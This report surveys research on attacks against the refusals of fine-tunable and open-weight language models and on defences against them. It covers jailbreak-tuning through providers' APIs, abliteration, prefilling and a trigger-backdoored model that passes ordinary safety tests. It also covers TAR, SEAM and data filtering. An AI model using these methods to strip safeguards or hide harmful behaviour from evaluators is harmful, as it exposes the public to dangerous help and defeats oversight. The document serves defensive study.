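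Fine-tuning also makes bans much less useful. Suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker whose attempts succeed 1.8% of the time then has a 3.5% chance of getting a harmful answer before a ban, by the formula in the previous section. If fine-tuning raises the success rate to 88.8%, that chance rises to 94%. A provider that offers fine-tuning can't rely on refused requests to identify attackers and has to look for harmful answers as well.

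OpenAI's screening in 2023 flagged none of the 100 harmful examples, though GPT-4 classified every one as harmful when Qi and colleagues used it to grade them. So better screening was possible, and providers have since improved it. But researchers have shown that screening examples one at a time is not enough.

### Better screening, stronger attacks

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, repeated the test in July 2025 on the strongest models that three leading developers let customers fine-tune.

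| Service | Models | Did the service screen training data? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 | Yes |
| AWS Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Yes |
| Google's Vertex AI | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | No |

The attack required only an ordinary customer's access. A training job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Murphy and colleagues scored answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless to the attacker) to 1 (as useful as possible), so a model that agreed to help but gave a vague answer got a low score.

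Their strongest method, which trained a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak, brought every model they fully tested close to the maximum score. Without fine-tuning, several well-known jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The researchers also gave four of the OpenAI models a general knowledge test. Three did about as well after the attack as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. An attacker could therefore usually make a model compliant without making it much less capable.

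Screening can force an attacker to use a less effective file, but it helps less when the model is easier to corrupt. Google didn't screen the data, so Murphy and colleagues could compare a file made to pass screening with an openly harmful one. The openly harmful file raised the score by about 50 percentage points more on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and by 10 to 20 points more on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Murphy and colleagues recommend treating the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of its "evil twin", a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. This seems right about refusals but too strong for a hosted service, because the provider can still block the fine-tuned model's answers and delete the model. The study didn't measure how much protection classifiers like those in the previous section would add. The scores also don't measure whether the answers were correct, so they are better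 evidence of compliance than of real danger.

### Before, during and after training

Li and colleagues divide defences by when they act. Only some of them are available to a developer that gives its weights away.

| When | What a provider can do | If anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Train refusals to resist later changes | Still possible |
| Before fine-tuning | Vet customers and screen their data | Not possible |
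| During fine-tuning | Mix in refusals, limit changes to the weights, reduce the influence of suspicious examples | Works only if the user chooses to do it |
| After fine-tuning | Test and repair the model, filter answers, monitor use, ban accounts | Works only if the user chooses to do it |

A developer can try to make refusals more durable before giving customers fine-tuning access. Qi and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals more in some areas, including malware, fraud and political campaigning, and suggested strengthening those first. Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning attacks. If this holds more generally, training against query attackers would also help against fine-tuning attacks. But they had few data points and knew of no method that had proved robust against fine-tuning.

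The provider has much more control during training, because it chooses what the training minimises. With customer data alone, that is the loss on the customer's examples. The provider can add two terms:

*L*(customer's examples) + λ · *L*(refusals) + μ · ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²

The second term penalises losing the ability to refuse, and the third penalises moving the weights *w* far from their original values *w*₀. The provider sets λ and μ, but someone who has the weights can set both to zero.

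Qi and colleagues tried the simplest version of this, mixing examples of refusals into the customer's file. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of answer to 91.8% of requests. Adding 100 refusals cut that to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca, adding 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. Mixing in refusals is easy and clearly worth doing, but it doesn't bring the rate back down to the original model's level.

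In *Antibody* (2026), a newer attempt at defence, the provider first gives the model safety training, then reduces the influence of harmful examples on the weights while training on the customer's file. This assumes that the provider fully controls the training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines defences for models with public weights, so it could use only the parts of such methods that a developer can apply before release.

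After fine-tuning, the provider can test the model and refuse to host it if it fails. But a test covers only the prompts its designers thought to include. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that would probably have passed an ordinary safety test. It gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the same requests contained a hidden trigger.

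Providers can also try to repair a model after a customer fine-tunes it. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes doing this with a single example. A provider could run this kind of repair on every customer's model without having to decide whether the customer meant any harm.

Fine-tuning threatens output filters less than other safeguards, because they don't depend on the model refusing. A provider can apply a text-only classifier to a tuned model as it would to any other. A probe that reads the model's internal activations may need new tests, because fine-tuning changes those activations.

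Li and colleagues found that a defence built for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another, and that how well a defence worked also depended on the model. A provider should therefore use defences at all three stages and test them together on the model it sells.

### What providers offer in late 2026

Most of the closed models that customers can fine-tune are no longer their developers' best. OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning, as the first section described. In July 2026 it stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so attackers could still use any they have already made after new training jobs end.

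Microsoft still sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. In May, it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated" general availability, so customers need approval (Microsoft, 2026). In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The provider therefore has to check what the grader rewards as well as what the uploaded file contains. Microsoft also extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

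The only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024. Bedrock also offers fine-tuning for several of Amazon's own Nova models.

Google has offered a more recent model for tuning. By July 2026, its tuning guide used Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example, two months after the model's release. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists security controls for tuning, including ones for where Google stores the data and who manages the encryption keys. These controls protect the customer's data but don't check whether it is harmful. Google may have added screening since Murphy and colleagues found none in 2025.

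GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore appear to be among the strongest closed models that customers can fine-tune. OpenAI already recommends that API customers replace the original GPT-5 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the hosted model is also downloadable

The large cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models for customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced the service for Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft offers fine-tuning for both models, as well as for Ministral 3B and Llama 3.3 70B. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1.

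The host of an open-weight model can run the same checks as the host of a closed one. Microsoft, for example, doesn't let customers download the models they fine-tune for its serverless service. But, as with Tinker, an attacker whose training file is rejected can train the original weights elsewhere. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each in an average of 15 minutes on H100 chips, which anyone can rent.

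Larger models require more hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes, and training all of them needs several times as much memory. The host's checks can therefore stop people who lack the money or skill to train the model themselves, and the host can keep a record of who tried.

The developer can't count on these checks, because it doesn't control every host. A developer that publishes a model's weights should plan for an attacker who holds them, even if most of its honest users fine-tune the model through a cloud service.

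### Train for accidents, limit access for attackers

Safety training for a fine-tunable model should assume that some customers will weaken its refusals by accident. These customers are probably far more common than attackers, and they aren't trying to get around the defences. A provider can measure how much typical customer data weakens refusals, strengthen refusals in the areas most affected, and add examples of refusals to every fine-tuning job. It shouldn't ban customers just because their models became less safe, since Qi and colleagues found that this can happen with innocent data.

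To guard against malicious customers, the provider should allow only as much access as its safeguards can withstand. It can test those safeguards by fine-tuning the model to comply with every request, placing it behind the usual filters and monitoring, and having skilled people attack the whole system. If the result is too dangerous, better refusal training is unlikely to fix it, and the provider should offer a weaker model or approve each customer individually.

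That test is demanding because fine-tuning can greatly increase the number of harmful answers the filters have to catch. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful answers, however the model was trained. If the model gives a harmful answer to 1.8% of requests, about 0.09% of requests produce a harmful answer that gets past the filter. If fine-tuning raises the model's rate to 88.8%, that share rises to about 4.4%, roughly 50 times as high.

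Limiting fine-tuning of closed models may drive honest customers to open-weight ones, where no provider has to check anything. Attackers can switch too, so there is little reason to restrict fine-tuning of an old closed model that is weaker than what anyone can download. Strict limits make the most sense for closed models that are much more capable than any open-weight one.

When a provider learns of a new attack, it can also retest every tuned model it hosts and delete the ones that fail.

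## Can refusals survive an attacker who holds the weights?

Researchers have trained models to keep refusing after an attacker changes their weights. Other researchers then attacked these models in many ways and got harmful answers from every model they tested. Some of this training makes an attack harder, but once one person succeeds, they can share the altered model with everyone. A developer that publishes a capable model's weights should therefore assume that attackers will soon have a version that doesn't refuse.

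### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It is a form of adversarial training in which the simulated attacker fine-tunes the model instead of changing its input. The training problem is

min over *w* of λ · E [ *L*_harm(attack(*w*)) ] + *L*_keep(*w*)

Here attack(*w*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over several such attacks. *L*_harm is high if the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than to refuse. *L*_keep protects the model's ordinary abilities by penalising errors on harmless text and changes to the hidden states that such text produces. The developer sets λ, the weight on resistance to tampering relative to those abilities.

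For the sourdough model, the developer would train a copy to give bread recipes for up to 64 steps, check whether the copy is now more likely to give a recipe than to refuse, and adjust the original so that the next copy is more likely to keep refusing after the same training. Doing this exactly would require calculating how a small change to the original weights affects the result of all those steps, which is impractical for a large model. TAR approximates this by computing the gradient at the copy's weights after the attack and applying it to the original weights.

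This simulated attacker is also limited, but in computation rather than in the size of the change. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the weights who could run about 500 steps of fine-tuning. They excluded attackers with a large fraction of the original model's training compute, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. They also excluded jailbreak prompts.

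TAR made refusals only slightly more robust. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, jailbreaks succeeded on average 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 63.9% of the time against the TAR version, which was also worse at conversation. CircuitBreaker helped against prompt attacks in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but it did worse than ordinary refusal training against fine-tuning, with jailbreaks succeeding 84.8% of the time.

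TAR did much better at keeping a model from relearning dangerous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues used it to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from a model, then attacked the model in 26 ways. After the attacks, the model averaged 35% on multiple-choice questions in the field, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model and 25% for guessing.

The protection depended on which attacks the developer had simulated. An earlier version of TAR failed against a two-stage attack, which brought accuracy back to 58.7%. Adding a short version of that attack to the training lowered accuracy after the full attack to 29.7%. So TAR can protect against an attack the developer knows about, but the developer of an open-weight model has to know about it before release.

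### Making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model instead of trying to make it fail. Their method, SEAM, solves

min over *w* of −log *L*(harmful answers) + α · *L*(refusals) + β · cos(*g*_h, *g*_b)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more training steps to bring them back. The second trains the model to refuse. In the third, *g*_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, *g*_b is the gradient of the loss on harmless tasks, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

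An attacker who takes a small step of size η to make harmful answers more likely changes the loss on harmless tasks by about

−η · ‖*g*_h‖ · ‖*g*_b‖ · cos(*g*_h, *g*_b)

If both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.01, a cosine of 0.8 lowers that loss by 0.008, so the model gets slightly better at harmless tasks, while a cosine of −0.8 raises it by the same amount. With the negative cosine, each step of retraining the sourdough model to give recipes would make it a little worse at everything else, and several hundred steps could leave it useless. But SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other only near the released weights, and nothing guarantees that they stay opposed as retraining moves the weights further away.

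In one test on Llama-2-7b, Wang and colleagues trained a model with SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it using seven others. Their strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 5 to 77.5 out of 100, while its average on ordinary tests fell only from 51.6% to 48.9%. The same attack left the SEAM model with a harmfulness score of 0, but its average on ordinary tests fell from 50.9% to 26.6%. Under the weakest attack, the SEAM model kept its abilities and its harmfulness score reached only 11.7.

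SEAM seems to leave the attacker with either a model that refuses or one that barely works, but Wang and colleagues tried only a few attacks designed with knowledge of it. A real attacker would probably want to teach the model one harmful skill while protecting its other abilities. Wang and colleagues left such attacks for later research, and they didn't test very large models.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

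Developers tested these defences with different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The tests used nine attacks: two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack that perturbs the model's internal representations while it answers.

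An automated search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. An attack can fail with one combination and succeed with another, and someone who has the weights can keep trying.

Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1. The score reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is, but not whether the instructions would work.

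They then selected the most harmful result for each pair, considering only settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search could pick a model that complies with every request but can no longer give useful help. For example, when the search considered only harmfulness, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The limit is also fair to defences like SEAM, since an attack that destroys the model doesn't count as a success.

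Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Measurement error could make the capability limit slightly imprecise, because the test used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. A model that gets 45% of them right has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, while the limit allows a drop of 4.5. This error might let through an attack that did slightly more damage than the limit allows, but it can't explain why no model resisted all nine attacks.

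The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. The most effective was a version of jailbreak-tuning, the method that Murphy and colleagues used against hosted models. Perturbing the embeddings did less harm to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters than fine-tuning did. Continuous adversarial training simulates a similar attack, so a developer who tested only against embedding perturbations could easily overestimate how well a model's refusals would survive its release.

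Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained with defences, including latent adversarial training and TAR. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the model had lost much of its capability before any attack. Another defence, CRL, trains the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. It made almost no difference against malicious attacks, but helped more against accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, where the average harmfulness score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without a defence.

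Hossain and colleagues also trained their own versions of seven defences on three models. TAR reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two. They didn't test SEAM but did test SDD, which is also meant to make a model's answers worse after harmful fine-tuning. On two of the models, SDD left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. They used each defence's default settings, and tuning two of them helped only against a much weaker attack.

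They ran a smaller search, with 30 combinations of settings, on two larger models. The table compares the larger models' harmfulness scores after attack with those of the smaller models in the same families.

| Model | Harmful fine-tuning | Jailbreak-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | Not compared |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | Not compared |

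These results are preliminary, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 are many times bigger than those tested. But the results give no reason to expect larger models to be harder to tamper with.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are both designed to defend a model against attackers who fine-tune it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) pointed out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that many attackers don't need to fine-tune the model, because it already contains the information they want.

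They tried abliteration, the kind of edit that Heretic automates, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Neither requires gradients. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in two standard sets that got a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
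| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration on AdvBench and only a little on BeaverTails. This makes sense, because its trap works only if the attacker follows the gradient of harmful training, and abliteration doesn't. The model didn't destroy itself either. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 63% before abliteration and 61.5% after.

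TAR held up better than SEAM. In a separate experiment by Kuo and colleagues on BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. On a third set of requests, HarmBench, they report success rates against TAR of both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test. TAR did better than SEAM at either rate, but the true gap could be anywhere from modest to very large. Some of the gap may also be because TAR made the model less capable, since a model that answers badly will produce fewer answers that a judge considers harmful.

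In the table, a request counts as answered if any of 96 variants of abliteration worked. That is realistic for an attacker who wants one particular answer and can try every variant. An attacker who wants to publish a single altered model has to choose one variant, so Kuo and colleagues also selected the best variant on one set of requests and tested it on others. On BeaverTails, the selected variant succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and 6% against TAR. On AdvBench, the figures were 84% and 30%. TAR may therefore be more useful against people who share altered models than the table suggests, at least until they try fine-tuning.

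Kuo and colleagues also tested fine-tuning attacks. After fine-tuning, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 76.6% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. SEAM did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' own tests. Kuo and colleagues trained their version on different data, which may have made it less effective, but a developer who adopted SEAM could easily have the same trouble.

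*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 study, found the same weakness in other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM, a small model with safety built into its original training. Combining malicious instructions with prefilling led to substantially more harmful answers, as did suppressing refusals inside the model. The study recommends that developers test attacks on prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model.

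These simple methods don't always work. *White box attacks on the best open weight model*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, reports that simple edits to the model's internal activity were much less effective against refusals than against political bias. But an attacker who can't remove refusals this way can still retrain the model.

### Adding abliteration to the training

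Kuo and colleagues proposed a partial repair called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which does for abliteration what TAR does for fine-tuning. At each step, the developer abliterates a copy of the model and then adjusts the original so that harmful answers become less likely even from such a copy. If abl(*w*) stands for the abliterated weights, the problem is

min over *w* of −γ₁ · log *L*(harmful answers; abl(*w*)) + γ₂ · *L*(refusals; *w*)

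The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part counts. Developers can use ART alone or add it to another defence. These are the success rates of abliteration on BeaverTails, in per cent:

| Other defence | Gemma-3-1B, without ART | Gemma-3-1B, with ART | Llama-3.1-8B, without ART | Llama-3.1-8B, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 49 | 99 | 65 |
| SEAM | 80 | 64 | 98 | 78 |
| TAR | 76 | 55 | 83 | 67 |

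ART reduced the success rate by 16 to 44 percentage points. But used alone on the Llama model, it did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. ART and TAR together lowered that to 43%, but an attacker who could choose between the two methods would use abliteration and get harmful answers to 67% of the requests, compared with 99% from the undefended model.

That is real progress, but it falls far short of a refusal that lasts. Dealing with one more attack also required a separate addition to the training. Nobody has shown that the combination would survive Hossain and colleagues' wider search, and an attacker can choose a method after seeing the defence.

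### Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

People who develop these defences often reply that the defences don't have to be perfect. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, but argue that it makes attacks initially take more money and effort, and that it should supplement other protections. The added expense and effort could deter people with little money or patience, and a delay could give others time to prepare for what the model can do.

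In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the training steps an attacker needed to restore biological weapons knowledge to versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had lost it. At four of the five training speeds they tried, a model defended with TAR took about 66 to 126 steps, roughly three times as many as the 20 to 33 steps for a model that used a method called ELM. At the slowest speed, TAR still held after 510 steps, but an attacker has no reason to train that slowly.

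The test was about knowledge, where TAR had its best results, so it probably overstates how well TAR protects refusals. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that researchers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when other people attack them.

Rosati and colleagues also asked how much a developer could slow down training in principle. The answer depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Where the loss curves sharply, training has to take small steps or it overshoots. For one of the fastest standard methods, on a simple bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps that guarantees getting within *e* of the lowest loss is about

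√(2*C*/*e*) · ‖*w*₀ − *w*₁‖

where *C* is the greatest curvature, *w*₀ the starting weights and *w*₁ the best ones. Making the loss 100 times as curved therefore multiplies the number of steps by 10.

The SpecDef defence raises the curvature of the loss without changing the model's answers. For example, if part of a model multiplies a number by 2, the developer can replace it with two parts that multiply by 200 and then by 0.01. The result is the same, but the loss curves 40,000 times as sharply with respect to the second weight. An attacker who uses one step size for the whole model has to keep it small enough for that weight, so every other weight changes very slowly.

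An attacker who knows what the developer did can reverse it, in this example by merging the two parts. Rosati and colleagues proved that a knowledgeable attacker can similarly undo a broad class of defences that slow training, including their own. The attacker can make training fast again while the model's size grows only linearly. They therefore distinguish preventing accidental misuse, where slower training helps, from stopping a motivated attacker. CRL's small benefit against harmless fine-tuning fits this distinction.

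### One person pays, everyone downloads

Not every attacker has to pay, which weakens the argument from cost. In an April 2026 evaluation, a tester fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests using less than $500 of computing power and about 10 hours of work, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* If 10,000 people used that altered copy, the cost would be less than 5 cents each. A defence that made the attack 100 times as expensive would still keep the cost under $5 each, and most of those people would pay nothing, because uploaders usually give their models away.

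Audiences of that size are realistic. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few popular models pull up the average, and the most downloaded had about 20 million. The site had flagged only 16.5% of the models as not suitable for all audiences.

Somebody still has to remove the refusals first, though, and a very strong defence could leave few people willing and able to do so. Suppose 1,000 people could remove a model's refusals, and each has a 1% chance of doing it and publishing the result. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%. If a defence cut the number of capable people to 100, the chance would still be 63%. A defence that cut it to 10 would be very valuable, because the chance would fall to about 10%.

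Current defences seem very far from making refusals too expensive to remove. Tripling the length of fine-tuning would raise the cost of a $500 job to about $1,500, and Heretic has already made abliteration easy to try. An attacker who never shares the result is also unaffected by how many others could do the same. Tamper resistance that made removal thousands of times more expensive would change this, but no one has demonstrated it for refusals.

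### Does size protect the largest models?

Sharing a file helps only people who can run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, as Forkast reported. Storing the weights alone takes at least 18 data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and retraining them takes more. Few people have that at home, which may be one reason 41% of the models in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* have only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

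The case for raising the attacker's cost is strongest when the attack is already expensive. Tripling a bill of a few hundred dollars would stop hardly anyone, but tripling a much larger one might stop some attackers. Hardware requirements also limit how many people can use an altered copy once someone has made it, which refusals can't do.

People can get around this limit by paying someone else to run the model. Venice.ai sells access to uncensored models, including one that costs $0.20 per million input tokens. It also offers a version of Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash made with Heretic. Its customers don't need the hardware or skill to alter a model. These models are much smaller than Kimi K3, but a company with enough chips could sell access to a larger one.

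A model's size also limits who can run it more than who can remove its refusals. A group that can afford to run Kimi K3 can probably afford to try abliteration, which requires no training, and can rent more chips for fine-tuning if that fails. States and well-funded criminal groups are the most likely to have the money, and the least likely to be stopped by a modest increase in cost.

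## What can protect an open-weight model if refusals cannot?

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model by filtering its training data, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little. Filtering has withstood much more retraining than safeguards added afterwards, but it doesn't stop an attacker who supplies the missing text, and it may not work for skills such as hacking. The developer can also remove the refusals itself before release and measure what the model can then do. This test doesn't protect anyone directly, but the developer needs the result to decide whether to release the weights.

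### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models from scratch after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. It tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on related but harmless facts.

Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. A program then searched the training data for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents passed at this point.
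2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scored the remaining documents. The filter removed those above a set threshold and kept the others.

For the sourdough model, the first stage might flag any page that mentions both "starter" and "proofing", and the second would put back a flagged novel about a baker. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

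O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and used the full two-stage filter on only a small part of this text. For the first 500 billion tokens, they filtered the data for both of their main filtered models by key terms alone, which removed 8.4% of documents, many of them harmless. For the last 50 billion, they used key terms alone for one model, which removed 9.4% of documents, and both stages for the other, which removed 5.0%.

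WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than one treated with circuit breaking, the retraining method behind CircuitBreaker. Filtering had only minor effects on the general tests, which included school and college biology.

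### How much retraining it withstands

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the unwanted subjects for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the unwanted knowledge afterward.

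Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The second figure may be too low for a full reversal, because O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant when the attack ended. But they agree that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

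They think the scarcity of good training text offers more protection. Building the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000, and an attacker might need experts to assemble something more dangerous. The argument is good when applied to knowledge that few people have written down, but much weaker for the documents the filter removed. Those came from a public collection of web pages, so an attacker could run a similar filter on the same pages and keep what it flags.

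### Supplying the missing text

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model if they can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. In the sourdough example, a filtered model can't recite any bread recipe, just as it can't recite the bakery's secret one, but it can still read a cookbook and explain it.

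O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could also read it without a model. That limits the danger, unless the attacker needs help understanding or using the document. A model with a search tool can also find such documents itself.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it covers part of what filtering misses. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

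### Knowledge, habits and skills

Filtering seems to work best on knowledge that comes from a small and recognisable set of documents. A review by Casper and colleagues found that removing a whole scientific field from the training data can provide a lasting safeguard, while removing toxic or generally harmful text does not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to describe how a virus spreads, but not to be rude or agree to a harmful request.

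Hacking is harder to classify. Network defenders need to know how attacks work, and much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which a developer can hardly remove from a model it sells to programmers. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful hacking knowledge from harmless knowledge. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still had the highest score in Amazon's comparison on the programming test DeepSWE.

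Removing a capability after discovering it is also hard. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a search for a method that developers could apply to a finished model, that would resist fine-tuning and abliteration, and that would leave related and unrelated skills intact. No method met all these requirements in the tests, which used harmless facts and programming tasks.

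### Does filtering work on larger models?

Some newer results on filtering training data are encouraging. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

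Models trained on filtered data could still learn to refuse. After refusal training, a model trained without the medical words refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did not learn to distinguish the two well, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the ignorance last longer. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them for a different kind of training. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model took one step that made the medical text less likely. In its simplest form this is the training formula from the first section with the minus sign changed to a plus:

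*w* ← *w* + η∇*L*(removed documents; *w*)

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
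| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

On the larger model, DETER withstood 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, with little effect on general text. It made the model slightly worse at biology questions than filtering alone did. But the 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning that DETER withstood are only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

The first row seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models withstood 305 million tokens, but the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers well, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether theirs could answer questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. If so, the low figures overstate how quickly an attacker would get useful help, but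 they are still a good reason not to treat 305 million tokens as a general result.

Maiwald and colleagues, including AISI staff, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins. Developers have already removed viral data from some of these models for safety. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36% as much with size on this task, but just as much as the unfiltered ones on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model.

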